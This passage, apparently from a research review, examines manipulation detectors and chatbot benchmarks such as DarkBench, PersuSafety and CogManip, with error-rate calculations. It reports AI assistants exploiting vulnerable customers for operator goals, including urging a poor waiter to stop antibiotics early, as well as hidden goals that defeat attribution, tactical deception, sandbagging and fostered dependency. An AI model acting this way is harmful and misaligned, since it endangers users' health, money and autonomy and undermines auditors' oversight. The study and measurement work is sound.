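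Part of the drop occurs because F1 falls when true cases are rarer, even if the detector is just as good at telling them from non-cases. A detector that finds 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest has an F1 of 0.86 if two-thirds of conversations are true cases, but 0.68 if only 15% are, as might happen with a single tactic. Predicting several labels also gives a detector more chances to be wrong. If it was right 90% of the time on each of 11 techniques, with independent errors, it would get all 11 right for only 31% of dialogues.

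The rest comes from overlap between the tactics. "After all I gave up for you" can be both an accusation and a way of playing the victim, and human annotators often disagreed about such labels too. Models tend to name too many tactics. Given no examples, GPT-4 Turbo found 88% of the dialogues in which someone played the victim, but only about one in 18 of its flags for that technique was right. For persuasion or seduction, 78% of its flags were right, but it found only 40% of the cases.

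BERT with BiLSTM also got a respectable score, but Contro and colleagues found that it often gave a conversation either no labels or nearly all of them. This suggests that it had mostly learned to recognise manipulation in general. Because the seven tactics in their dataset often occur together, labelling this way gave it a higher F1 than Gemini on five of them. Gemini's pattern of labels was closer to the human annotators', so its labels are probably more helpful for telling a user which tactic someone is using, even though the two models' average scores were equal.

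### On the device or on a remote server

The most accurate detectors of manipulation in general are large models that run on someone else's servers. To use one, a person has to send it the conversation, which might be an argument with a partner or messages about money or illness. The other person has usually not agreed to this. A small model on a phone or laptop avoids the problem because the text never leaves the device.

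The ChatbotManip results show roughly how much accuracy is lost in exchange for that privacy. Out of 100 manipulative conversations, BERT with BiLSTM, a small model, would find 83 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would find 96. For every 100 conversations each model flagged, the small model would be wrong about 21 and Gemini about 13. Contro and colleagues chose their small models partly because they might run on a device, but they didn't test this. They conclude that none of the detectors is good enough for real-world oversight yet.

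There are options in between. Sheshanarayana and colleagues fine-tuned their courtroom agents on a single RTX 3060, a gaming graphics card, although it limited how long they could train and ruled out larger models. A law firm or a charity could run a model of that size on its own computer. Alternatively, a small model could screen conversations on the device and ask the user before sending a doubtful one to a larger model. This would reduce false alarms and keep most messages private, but cases the small model missed would never reach the larger one.

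The case for keeping detection on the device is strong for messages between people, even if it makes detection less accurate. It is weaker for conversations with a company's chatbot, because the company already has the text. The customer's bigger concern there is who runs the detector, since a company checking its own sales assistant has a reason to prefer a detector that rarely flags anything. A browser extension with a small model could give the customer an independent check. It would only need to recognise exploitative sales pushes, and a small fine-tuned model beat the zero-shot judges at that task in the airline study.

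## Checking how often a detector is wrong

People can shout, swear and insult each other without manipulating each other. "You're an idiot and I'm leaving" is an insult followed by an honest statement of intent. Language models often flag exchanges like this as manipulative anyway, and software that flagged every quarrel would be useless to couples who argue.

### Rude language mistaken for manipulation

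Wang and colleagues checked 1,378 flagged film dialogues by hand while building their dataset, and 914 were false alarms. They noticed that ChatGPT and GPT-4 tended to flag dialogues containing profanity or other nastiness, even when nobody was trying to manipulate anyone. They then tested three models on the 899 dialogues that all three annotators had judged not manipulative.

| Model | Harmless dialogues flagged | False-alarm rate |
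|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 312 of 899 | 35% |
| Llama-2-13B | 879 of 899 | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B | 895 of 899 | 99.6% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that a detector flags. It differs from the share of flags that are wrong, which depends on how many harmless texts there are. In the earlier check, 66% of flags were wrong (914 of 1,378).

GPT-4 Turbo's false-alarm rate on ordinary film dialogue is probably below 35%, because the filtering favoured dialogues that the model had already flagged as suspicious. But the researchers reworded much of the profanity before labelling, to spare the students, and the model might have flagged more dialogues in their original wording.

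Wang and colleagues didn't count how many of the 312 false alarms involved rude language. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked most closely at the reasons for false alarms in *Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques*. They read some of the explanations GPT-4o gave for its answers and found that it put too much weight on particular words and treated fragmented or informal speech, harmless conflicts and vague replies as manipulative. They call this a pilot check and don't say how many explanations they read, so it suggests possible causes but doesn't show how often each one leads to a false alarm.

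Their published scores do allow an estimate of the false-alarm rate. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o had a precision of 74.1%, a recall of 95.2% and an accuracy of 73.9%, which imply that it flagged about 72% of the harmless dialogues. Telling it to think step by step raised that rate to about 77%, while giving it three worked examples left the rate at about 71%. Combining the two methods, with examples of step-by-step reasoning written by two students, lowered the rate to about 43%. The published figures for that last test imply a slightly different mix of dialogues, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller or larger than it looks.

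Training a detector on offensive language doesn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on offensive Reddit comments, and it still flagged nearly every film dialogue as manipulative. RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned on hate speech in comments on Fox News articles, detected none of the manipulative dialogues. Manipulation can occur without offensive words, as when a mother says she supposes she'll spend Christmas alone.

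### Scores that an always-yes detector can match

A detector that labeled every dialogue manipulative would be right on 68.4% of the 583 test dialogues that Wang and colleagues used, because 399 of them were manipulative. Llama-2-13B was right on 69.6%, or seven more dialogues.

| Detector | Accuracy | F1 for "manipulative" | Macro F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 68.4% | 0.81 | 0.41 | 50% |
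| Llama-2-13B, no examples | 69.6% | 0.82 | 0.45 | 52% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no examples | 65.7% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 64% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of manipulative dialogues that a detector gets right and the share of harmless ones that it gets right. It is 50% for any detector that always gives the same answer. GPT-4 Turbo ranks last of the three by accuracy and ordinary F1, but first by macro F1 and balanced accuracy. It is the only one that distinguishes the two kinds of dialogue to any useful degree.

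The F1 of an always-yes detector is easy to work out. Its recall is 1 and its precision is the share of texts that are manipulative, $\pi$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

Contro and colleagues report the share of ChatbotManip's simulated chats that annotators found manipulative for each kind of instruction. Averaging these shares, weighted by the number of chats, gives an estimate of about 67% for $\pi$, so a detector that always answers yes would have an F1 of about 0.80.

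BERT with BiLSTM scored 0.81 for manipulation in general, which is little improvement over a detector that always answers yes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.91 is a real improvement. If the data had the 80/10/10 mix of instructions that the paper describes elsewhere, always answering yes would score about 0.86, which is higher than BERT with BiLSTM's score.

Both detectors also raise more false alarms than their F1 scores suggest. If 67% of the conversations were manipulative, as estimated, the published precision and recall imply that BERT with BiLSTM flagged about 45% of the harmless conversations and Gemini about 29%. These mistakes had little effect on precision because only about a third of the conversations were harmless.

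### When manipulation is rare

In most real collections of conversations, harmless ones are the large majority. If $r$ is recall, $f$ is the false-alarm rate and $\pi$ is now the base rate (the share of all conversations in the collection that are manipulative), then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

If 1% of conversations are manipulative, a detector with GPT-4 Turbo's recall of 0.68 and false-alarm rate of 312/899 would find 68 of the 100 manipulative conversations in a set of 10,000. It would also flag about 3,436 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only about 2% of its flags (68 of 3,504) would be right.

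For half of the flags to be right, the number of false alarms would have to equal the number of true cases found, so

$$f = \frac{r\pi}{1-\pi} = \frac{0.68 \times 0.01}{0.99} \approx 0.0069.$$

The detector could then wrongly flag about one harmless conversation in 146. That would mean about six false alarms on the 899 harmless film dialogues, instead of 312.

| Share of conversations that are manipulative | Flags that are right, at GPT-4 Turbo's false-alarm rate | False-alarm rate at which half of flags are right |
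|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | 29% |
| 10% | 18% | 7.6% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.69% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.07% |

These figures are calculated from a 2023 model's results and the assumed 1%, and nobody has measured how the model would do on 10,000 real conversations. Newer models may be better, and requests for recipes or help with spreadsheets should cause fewer false alarms than arguments in films. But a detector's false alarm rate would have to be about 50 times lower before half of its flags were right, and easier material alone probably wouldn't lower it that much. Contro and colleagues likewise expect that monitoring many conversations with their own detectors would produce far too many false alarms for each true case.

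How much a detector's errors matter depends on how its flags are used. If a researcher reads only the flagged conversations, a detector whose flags are right 2% of the time still cuts the reading by about two-thirds, though it misses a third of the true cases. If the same detector tells people that their partners are manipulating them, 49 out of 50 warnings will be false, which could do serious damage.

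### Data from somewhere else

The calculation also assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same when the conversations change, which they often don't. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, looked for eight chatbot behaviours that might lead to psychological harm. Some are close to manipulation, such as asking users to stay because the chatbot needs them, while others, such as claiming to have a body, are not. The researchers trained their detectors on machine-written conversations and ran them on excerpts from real ones that users of the companion app Replika had posted on Reddit.

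| Detector | Precision on held-out synthetic data | Estimated precision on Replika excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple linear classifier | 76.3% | 38.1% |
| Linear classifier, then an LLM judge to confirm | 86.0% | 76.3% |

The Replika estimates are rough because they rest on only 100 flags, which the researchers checked by hand, and cover six of the eight behaviours. Still, the simpler detector's precision fell by half. The two-step design kept more of its precision, perhaps because the LLM judge was not trained on the synthetic data.

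The judge may have had a different weakness. When Akpinar and colleagues used it alone, it flagged 26.7% of Replika's replies as claiming a physical body. About three-quarters of those replies contained actions between asterisks, as is usual in role-play. The researchers had excluded role-play from their synthetic data, and they leave open whether the judge took fiction literally or detected something the classifiers had missed.

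A good score on new data also needs checking. *ConVAWG* (2026) presents 6,171 machine-written conversations about violence against women and girls, each with an escalation level from 0 (normal interaction) to 4 (severe threats or violence). A detector trained only on the MentalManip film dialogues had a macro F1 of 0.755 on these conversations, and it flagged a larger share of them at each higher level. The researchers take this as evidence that the conversations are realistic. But they had rewritten some of the abuser's lines to be more toxic, with stronger changes at higher levels, so a detector that had only learned to react to hostile language would show the same pattern.

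### A large test on sales assistants

The voucher example comes from a study by Jiang and colleagues, who measured many of these errors on one dataset of 619,600 replies from 15 models. They wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each, in 12 areas including health, insurance and travel. For each decision, they asked each model 20 times which option it recommended, without giving it a goal. They kept the decision for that model only if at least 12 answers were clear and at least 80% of those chose the same option. They then set the operator's goal to the other option, so an assistant that pushed it was departing from its usual advice.

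Each customer message disclosed one of four situations (being anxious, short of money, unfamiliar with the subject or without anyone to talk to) or its opposite. With five versions of the system prompt and two replies per combination, each decision produced $4 \times 2 \times 5 \times 2 = 80$ replies per model. The table shows the share of the nine open-source models' replies that pushed the goal.

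| System prompt | Replies pushing the goal |
|---|---|
| No goal | 13.9% |
| Open goal | 54.1% |
| Hide the goal and sound like a neutral adviser | 26.2% |
| The goal is company policy, approved by management and lawyers | 62.5% |
| 100 points if the customer chooses the goal | 69.3% |

GPT-6.1-sol was the only one of the 15 models that largely ignored the goal, pushing it in at most 2.1% of replies under any prompt.

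The researchers measured targeting as the extra exploitation that a goal caused for vulnerable customers compared with matched ones:

$$\tau = (e_{\text{goal, vulnerable}} - e_{\text{no goal, vulnerable}}) - (e_{\text{goal, matched}} - e_{\text{no goal, matched}}),$$

where each $e$ is the share of replies that use the customer's disclosure as a reason or as pressure to take the goal option. With an open goal, $\tau$ for the open-source models was 10.4 percentage points for money worries and 6.7 for anxiety. It was zero for having nobody to talk to and slightly negative for lack of knowledge.

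In one reply, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite had the goal of getting a waiter who was short of money to stop a ten-day course of antibiotics on day four. The reply expressed sympathy about his finances and called the remaining pills "mostly just an expensive precaution". A detector that relied on hostile language would miss this reply.

### Three tasks of unequal difficulty

Jiang and colleagues used their detectors for three tasks. Screening means finding exploitative pushes among all replies. Separation means distinguishing exploitative pushes from those that don't exploit the customer's disclosure, such as ordinary sales talk. Attribution means determining whether an operator's goal caused a push, since models sometimes push an option without such a goal.

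| Task | AUROC from word counts | AUROC from fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 83–86% | 94–97% |
| Separation | 67–70% | 85–92% |
| Attribution | 84–87% | 86–90% |

Word counts alone do fairly well at screening and attribution, so pushy replies must have a recognisable vocabulary. Separation depends more on how a reply uses what the customer said. On that task, the best fine-tuned detector was 79% accurate from the reply alone and 83% with the customer's message, while the zero-shot judges averaged at most 62%. Paraphrasing the replies and banning giveaways such as "given your" lowered AUROC for separation by only 3.2 points, so the detector wasn't relying only on stock phrases.

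The comparison is a little unfair to the zero-shot judges. The labels came from two other language models, which scored each reply sentence by sentence and checked whether it steered towards a stated goal. The zero-shot judges weren't told the goal. Their poor scores show that asking a cheap or small model a simple question isn't enough, but a more detailed prompt might do better.

The labels seem sound for clear cases. Two people checked 300 replies, and on the 252 where they agreed, the label shared by the two labelling models matched theirs 96% of the time. But the training and test sets leave out replies on which the models disagreed, so the 83% figure is probably too high for borderline replies.

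The test sets for separation also had equal numbers of exploitative and other pushes. Jiang and colleagues tested screening more realistically, on all the open-source replies with no goal or an open goal, 9.1% of which were exploitative pushes. Precision was 53% to 65%, and recall was 58% to 67%. The best of these detectors had a false-alarm rate of about 3.6%, far below GPT-4 Turbo's on the film dialogues. If only 1% of replies were exploitative and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about 16% of its flags would be correct. That could be good enough to choose transcripts for a person to read, but not to penalise a business automatically.

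### Who the detectors miss

The detectors missed exploitation more often among the customers they are supposed to protect. On open-source models' replies to people short of money, the best separation detector missed 28.6% of exploitative pushes, compared with 10.4% for matched customers who said money was no issue. On closed-source models, the gap was wider, at 30.4% against 3.3%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that replies to customers who are distressed or short of money often mention the situation out of sympathy, using mostly the same words as an exploitative reply. They recommend a lower threshold or human review for these customers. A lower threshold would catch more exploitation but also flag more sympathetic replies.

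Replies from unfamiliar models were less of a problem. Leaving a model family out of training lowered AUROC for separation by only 1.4 points, and leaving out a subject area such as travel lowered it by 0.2. The drop was much larger for a new vulnerability. A detector trained on three of the four situations and tested on the remaining one had an AUROC of 73.0%, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained on the same amount of data covering all four. This means it ranked a true case below a non-case 27% of the time instead of 16%.

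This may be because assistants use a different tactic in each situation. They mostly responded to money worries by presenting the cost as a saving or an investment, and to anxiety by offering relief. When customers had nobody to talk to, assistants most often offered to be the one they could rely on. A detector that has learned these patterns could still miss an assistant that exploits a recent bereavement. Even new wordings of the four familiar situations lowered AUROC by 6.2 points.

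### When the operator hides its goal

Suppose a platform finds an exploitative reply and wants to know whether the airline is to blame. A detector trained on replies with an open goal can work well for this if the airline's instructions are equally open, but it can be useless if the goal is hidden.

| Instruction to the open-source assistant | AUROC for attribution |
|---|---|
| Open goal | 94.9% |
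| Hide the goal and write like a caring friend | 88.3% |
| Hide the goal and write like a neutral adviser | 61.2% |
| Hide the goal and give only plain facts | 48.0% |

For closed-source models posing as neutral advisers, AUROC was 53.3%, barely better than guessing. On 50 pushes from assistants with the neutral-adviser instruction, the detector was right 58% of the time, and the two human annotators 56% and 66%. Detectors still separated exploitative pushes from other pushes about as well as before, with an AUROC of around 90%. An auditor may therefore be able to show that an assistant exploited a customer, but not that anyone told it to.

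Training on a mix of instructions, including the neutral-adviser one, raised attribution on the closed-source models from 53.3% to 84.3%. This helps only if the auditor can guess roughly how operators will hide their goals. Training on the open, caring-friend and plain-facts instructions gave 81.7% on the neutral-adviser replies from open-source models, but a mix with no hidden goals gave only 59.5%. More simply, platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals, as Jiang and colleagues also propose, and then look the goal up instead of inferring it.

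These results come from single replies in English to invented customers choosing between two options. A real support chat can last 20 messages, and an assistant could apply pressure gradually without any one reply looking exploitative. The operator's goal also always conflicted with the model's own recommendation, so the results provide little evidence about an assistant that exploits someone's worries to sell an option it would have recommended anyway.

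### A checklist for published scores

- Calculate what "always yes" and "always no" would score on the same test. For F1, "always yes" scores $2\pi/(1+\pi)$.
- Look for the false-alarm rate on heated but harmless conversations. A low rate on small talk is much easier to achieve.
- Recalculate precision for a realistic base rate, and try a rate ten times lower as well.
- Check whether the test left out texts on which the labellers disagreed.
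- Compare the sources of the training and test texts. If the same model wrote both, expect a lower score elsewhere.
- Find the results for the people the tool is meant to protect, since a good average can hide a high miss rate for them.
- Check what a correct flag would establish. Finding a tactic doesn't show who is responsible for it or whether it changed anyone's mind.

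## Testing whether chatbots write manipulative text

In a behaviour benchmark, researchers either send a chatbot a fixed set of prompts or have another model play a user who talks to it for several turns. An LLM judge then scores the replies against a rubric, a written list of the behaviours to look for. The result is usually a rate for each category of behaviour. For example, if a chatbot answers 100 prompts about which chatbot is best, and the judge marks 30 of the answers as favouring the chatbot's maker, its brand bias rate is 30%.

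That rate depends on the prompts and the judge as well as the chatbot. Prompts that invite a behaviour produce more of it, and a stricter judge finds more of it in the same replies.

### An early tool without results

*Manipulative Expression Recognition (MER) and LLM Manipulativeness Benchmark* (Pihlakas, 2023) describes a program entered in a hackathon on safety benchmarks. A user gives the program a transcript, and it sends two prompts to an OpenAI model. One instructs the model to label passages in the conversation using a list that includes "ignoring", "diminishing" and "victim playing". The other has no list and instructs the model to describe how each person communicates. The program then records where each labelled passage starts and ends, and counts how often each speaker received each label. It puts any label that wasn't on the list in a separate field.

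Pihlakas built the list by reading ChatGPT's open-ended descriptions and adding keywords from them. This takes little work, but the list mostly contains what ChatGPT already detects. Some labels mean the same thing because ChatGPT doesn't always use the same word, so one passage can add to several counts. Others, such as "impatience" and "aggression", describe bad manners more than manipulation.

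A later version replaces people's names with "Person A" and "Person B" and runs the labelling several times. A label's confidence score is the share of runs in which it appears. The score measures consistency, not accuracy, since a wrong label that appeared in every run would still score 100%.

Pihlakas planned to test whether chatbots become manipulative when the user is manipulative, and whether they manipulate users whose messages are harmless. In January 2026, the project's code page, levitation-opensource's *Manipulative Expression Recognition (MER) and LLM Manipulativeness Benchmark* (2023), still listed both tests as plans, along with a set of expert labels to check its manipulation-recognition tool against. The project has published no benchmark results, and nobody knows the tool's error rate. The test with harmless messages would still be worth running, because most later benchmarks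 use prompts or instructions that encourage bad behaviour.

### DarkBench

A dark pattern is a design that steers users against their own interests, such as a cancel button that is hard to find. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for dark patterns in chatbots' replies. They wrote example prompts by hand, had language models generate more, and ended up with 660. Fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, all from 2024 or earlier, answered each prompt once. Three LLM judges then labelled all 9,240 replies.

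| Category | What counts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | GPT-4o as judge | People (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship | 49% | 73% | 77% | 67% |
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarising it | 49% | 66% | 79% | 53% |
| Harmful generation | Writing harmful content on request | 56% | 50% | 55% | 50% |
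| Anthropomorphization | Seeming to be a person | 18% | 40% | 35% | 27% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the chatbot's own maker | 15% | 19% | 29% | 14% |
| Sycophancy | Bending the truth to suit the user's views | 4% | 8% | 13% | 8% |
| All six | | 32% | 43% | 48% | 35% |

Other papers usually quote a figure of 48% from DarkBench, but it comes from the GPT-4o judge alone. The Claude judge found a third fewer dark patterns in the same replies.

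Three people also labelled 1,680 of the replies. Kran and colleagues don't give the rates these people found, but their agreement figures allow an estimate. For each judge, let $A$ be the share of replies on which the judge and the people agreed, $a$ the share of the people's flags that the judge also raised, and $J$ the share of all flagged replies that both sides flagged. If people flagged a share $h$ of the replies, both sides flagged $ah$ and at least one side flagged $ah/J$. The difference between these is the disagreement, $1 - A$, so

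$$h = \frac{1-A}{a\,(1/J - 1)}.$$

For the GPT-4o judge, this gives $0.14 / (0.96 \times 0.41) \approx 0.36$. The other two judges' figures give 0.34 and 0.35. Rounding can put these estimates off by a few points, but by human judgment the overall rate was probably closer to 35% than 48%. GPT-4o raised 96% of the flags that people did, but people rejected roughly a quarter of its flags overall and about 60% of its flags for brand bias.

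DarkBench is more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how often they misbehave. All three judges gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the lowest overall rate (30% according to GPT-4o) and GPT-3.5 Turbo the highest or joint highest (61%).

The prompts also strongly encourage the behaviour they test. In one, the user wants to talk to someone nice every day and tells the chatbot that it seems friendly. Kran and colleagues describe the prompts as adversarial and the high rates as expected. They also couldn't test the private system prompts that companies add to their products. The rates are therefore not estimates of how often ordinary users encounter these patterns.

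### DarkBench+ and visible reasoning

*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 10 categories, 24 subcategories and 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. Two of the new categories apply to every model. Asymmetry abuse means exploiting a user's admitted lack of knowledge, for example by recommending something that benefits the developer. Substantive evasion means dodging a difficult question instead of answering it or admitting ignorance. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4-Flash judged the replies by majority vote. Three experts checked about 23% of the data, but the main paper doesn't report how well the experts agreed with the model judges.

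Across nearly 40 models, the average rate was 28.2% in Chinese and 28.9% in English. User retention had by far the highest rates, at 72.4% and 75.2%, and accounted for about a third of the average. Asymmetry abuse, the category closest to what the airline assistant did with its voucher, averaged 17.8%.

Google's Gemma 3 27B had the highest overall rates, at 37.1% in Chinese and 43.6% in English. Claude Opus 4 in its thinking mode had the lowest, at 17.9% in Chinese and 11.7% in English. The published English figure is probably a mistake, because the model's eight category rates in English average 16.8%, which is still the lowest of any model.

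The lower rates on DarkBench+ don't necessarily mean that newer models behave better than those in DarkBench. Llama 3 70B, whose weights are public and fixed, also scored lower on DarkBench+. Its average was 61% on DarkBench, according to the GPT-4o judge, and about 30% on the English half of DarkBench+. Its rate for anthropomorphization fell from 60% to zero. Most of that drop must come from the prompts and the judging.

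Liu, Jing and colleagues also leave refusals out of the calculation, which could make cautious models look much worse than they are. Suppose a cautious model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and writes something harmful in response to 10 of the other 20. Its rate would be 50%, the same as that of a model that refuses nothing and writes something harmful half the time.

The last two categories are for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Credibility hijacking means presenting the thinking in a way that makes users overestimate how reliable the answer is. Sophistry means using fallacies or selective evidence in the thinking to mislead users. Across ten models, the average rate was 26.7% for credibility hijacking and 27.4% for sophistry. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate of sophistry (5% in Chinese and 7% in English) but the second-highest rate of credibility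 hijacking (49% and 51%), so the two categories seem to measure different things.

Both definitions depend on purpose, which a judge can't see, and a fallacy in a chain of reasoning may just be an error. The models also had to write their thinking between special markers. OpenAI doesn't release the raw reasoning of o3, one of the ten models, so its marked text was probably a separate account written for the test. That account could still mislead a reader, but it is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

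Liu, Jing and colleagues conclude that thinking modes have mixed effects and sometimes make models slightly worse. In their own table, the average rate fell slightly with thinking on for all four models they tested both ways, although some individual categories got worse.

### DarkPatterns-LLM

*DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025) presents 401 prompts in seven harm categories, each with a harmful reply and a safe one. It reports that six models scored between 71.8 and 89.7 on a "Manipulation Resistance Index", with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring highest.

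DarkPatterns-LLM is a detection benchmark and, despite its name, doesn't test whether models resist manipulating people. The models read the harmful replies and decided whether they were safe and which harm they involved. As Asif and colleagues describe the procedure, the models never classified the safe replies, so a model that called everything unsafe would get every safe-or-unsafe question right, and the test would not reveal its false alarms.

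The results have other problems. Asif and colleagues refer readers to an earlier section for definitions of their four scores, but the main text doesn't define them. Three of the published accuracies for economic harm seem impossible. That category has 50 examples, so each accuracy should be an even percentage, but GPT-4 scored 79%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 75% and Mistral Large 2 69%. Partial credit could explain this, but the paper doesn't mention any.

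Asif and colleagues also credit their four-layer pipeline with a gain of more than 20 points over simple classifiers. But they compare large models such as Claude with classifiers trained on two other datasets, so the gain could come entirely from the better models.

Models were worst at recognising harm to autonomy, the category closest to manipulation, averaging about 71%. They were best at recognising physical harm, which covers unsafe instructions that need not manipulate anyone. But there are only 56 autonomy examples. Asif and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is small, relies on simulated scenarios and tests detection rather than prevention.

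### PersuSafety

Fixed prompts can't show pressure that builds over a conversation. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, therefore had models talk to each other in a framework called PersuSafety. OpenAI's o1 drafted the tasks and people removed the implausible ones, leaving 472 with harmful goals, such as financial scams, and 100 with neutral goals. The tested model plays the persuader, who knows the goal and the true facts, and GPT-4o plays the target, who doesn't. The target has to accept or reject each request the persuader makes. The conversation ends when the target accepts or after 15 turns.

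People checked whether each model refused the harmful tasks. When a model went ahead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the conversation for 15 unethical strategies on a scale from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). People also checked its assessments and found 92.6% of them accurate.

The eight models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two small Llama models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the harmful tasks, but it used unethical strategies heavily in the ones it accepted. Mistral-7B accepted most of the harmful tasks.

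The strategy scores aren't strictly comparable, because each model's scores cover only the tasks it accepted, and Claude accepted a small and perhaps unusual selection. Still, a model's refusal rate is a poor guide to how it behaves once it agrees to persuade someone.

Liu, Xu and colleagues ran further tests on four of the models. When the persuaders had information about a target's weaknesses, such as anxiety or a dislike of conflict, they adapted their tactics to exploit those weaknesses, even when their goals were neutral. They also used more unethical strategies when they had something to gain or were under time pressure.

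In all of these tests, the model has instructions to persuade someone. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) examines whether models try to persuade people without such instructions. In one experiment, the researchers steered models by altering their internal activations. No model attempted persuasion on uncontroversially harmful topics, and overall the steered models didn't differ significantly from the unaltered ones.

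### CogManip and the effect of the stated objective

*CogManip* gives the tested models even more encouragement to manipulate. Each model receives a goal, an order never to mention it, and a description of the user's weaknesses. It then talks for four turns with a user simulated by GPT-4o, writing down its strategy before each reply. The user sees only the replies. Another copy of GPT-4o judges both the replies and the notes, scoring each of the 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 150.

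Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 all had average manipulation scores above 30, significantly higher than the other nine models. They are also four of the five models with the highest general ability on a public leaderboard. The fifth, GPT-5.4, scored significantly lower, so more capable models don't always manipulate more.

Two of the three most common strategies, tactical deception and strategic sandbagging, follow almost directly from the instructions. Tactical deception means appearing to share the user's aims while hiding other intentions, and strategic sandbagging here means disguising a guiding aim as neutrality. A model with a goal it must never mention can hardly avoid both unless it ignores the goal.

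The researchers then changed the objective for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 and collected 4,000 more conversations. One new instruction, the benign one, was to be objective and complete and to respect the user's autonomy. The other was to put a particular outcome first, such as steering the user to one option, prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent. The table shows how DeepSeek-V3.2's average scores changed from the original ones.

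| Strategy | Outcome-first instruction | Benign instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency | +0.70 | −1.41 |
| Emotional blackmail | +0.36 | −1.03 |
| Fabrication | −0.47 | −0.60 |
| Faking authority | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| Feint and bait | −0.23 | −0.39 |

The instructions clearly affected DeepSeek-V3.2's responses, although some of the rise in dependency came from the model simply following them, since increasing dependence was one of the goals. GPT-5.4's scores for the riskiest strategies didn't change under either instruction.

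Fabrication, faked authority and feints became less common under both instructions, and the researchers take this as a sign that DeepSeek-V3.2 manipulates spontaneously, without explicit prompting. The data don't support that, because the original scenarios already included a hidden goal. Akbulut and colleagues' experiments with Gemini 3 Pro didn't have a condition without a goal either, so their 8.8% figure doesn't measure spontaneous manipulation. Jiang and colleagues included a condition without a goal in the airline study.

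The benign instruction also raised DeepSeek-V3.2's scores for tactical deception and strategic sandbagging. The researchers suggest that cautious wording may explain the increase. It could also mean that the judge can't distinguish neutrality from a pretence of it.

### ImpactBench

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) covers far more than manipulation. It turns 26 benchmarks into 809 metrics, each measuring a behaviour that helps or harms users, such as guiding a student towards a solution or doing the work for them. Each of ten models had six simulated conversations per metric, 48,540 in all, with scenarios for teenagers and adults.

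The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for good behaviour and avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the tests for harm. The majority verdict of experts matched the LLM judge's verdict in 83.3% of the cases the experts reviewed, with a kappa of 0.667.

The harms also include problems such as weak responses to a crisis and poor teaching, so the 53.1% doesn't mean that models manipulated users in the other 46.9% of tests. Measuring manipulation alone would require picking out the relevant metrics. The public website allows this because it links the scores to the transcripts. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues leave open when an attempt to keep a user engaged becomes manipulative.

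### One reply under two rubrics

One of DarkBench's published replies shows how much a score depends on the rubric. Llama 3 70B tells the user who wants to talk to someone nice every day that this is sweet, that it would "be delighted to chat with you every day" and that it is always there to listen. The scores below are based on one reading of the definitions and on the reply alone.

| Rubric | Item | Score | Reason |
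|---|---|---|---|
| DarkBench | User retention | Yes | It offers something like a daily friendship |
| DarkBench | Anthropomorphization | Yes | "Delighted" suggests feelings |
| DarkBench | The other four | No | |
| CogManip | Sycophancy (flattery and excessive empathy) | 2 of 10 | It is mildly flattering |
| CogManip | Dependency | 2 of 10 | It promises constant availability but doesn't discourage other company |
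| CogManip | The other 13 | 0 | |

DarkBench counts this reply towards the user retention rate as fully as it would count a plea not to leave, while *CogManip* gives it 4 points out of 150.

The second score could change even if the reply stayed the same. If the model had written in its strategy notes that the user was lonely and that daily chats would keep her coming back, the judge might raise dependency to 5 and add tactical deception. The second score is closer to most people's idea of manipulation, which depends partly on the speaker's intent. But neither the user nor an outside auditor would normally see those notes.

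### Whether brand bias and human-like talk are manipulation

A chatbot that recommends its own maker's model may be manipulating the user, but it may also be right. In 2024, GPT-4 was a reasonable answer to a question about the best chatbot, so its high brand bias rate doesn't show that OpenAI trained it to advertise. Kran and colleagues state in their abstract that some models "are explicitly designed to favor their developers' products", but their evidence shows only what the models wrote, not why they wrote it. A better test would compare a model's ranking of chatbots with independent rankings or with rival models' rankings.

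They argue that brand bias should be included because it works as a disguised advertisement and hinders fair comparison. That is a good argument where the bias is real. Users expect an assistant to be impartial and can't see how its developer trained it, so the influence would be hidden in the sense that Susser and colleagues require.

Human-like talk is harder to classify. Kran and colleagues cite research finding that it can comfort people and reduce loneliness, but also that it increases trust and compliance and can make people believe a chatbot has feelings. They conclude it is a dark pattern "when used irresponsibly", but the rubric omits that condition and covers any reply that seems to come from a person and could misinform the user about what the chatbot is. On Noggle's account, a user who knows she is talking to software and enjoys its warmth hasn't been manipulated, because she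 isn't making a mistake, but someone who stops seeing friends because he thinks the chatbot would miss him is making a mistake.

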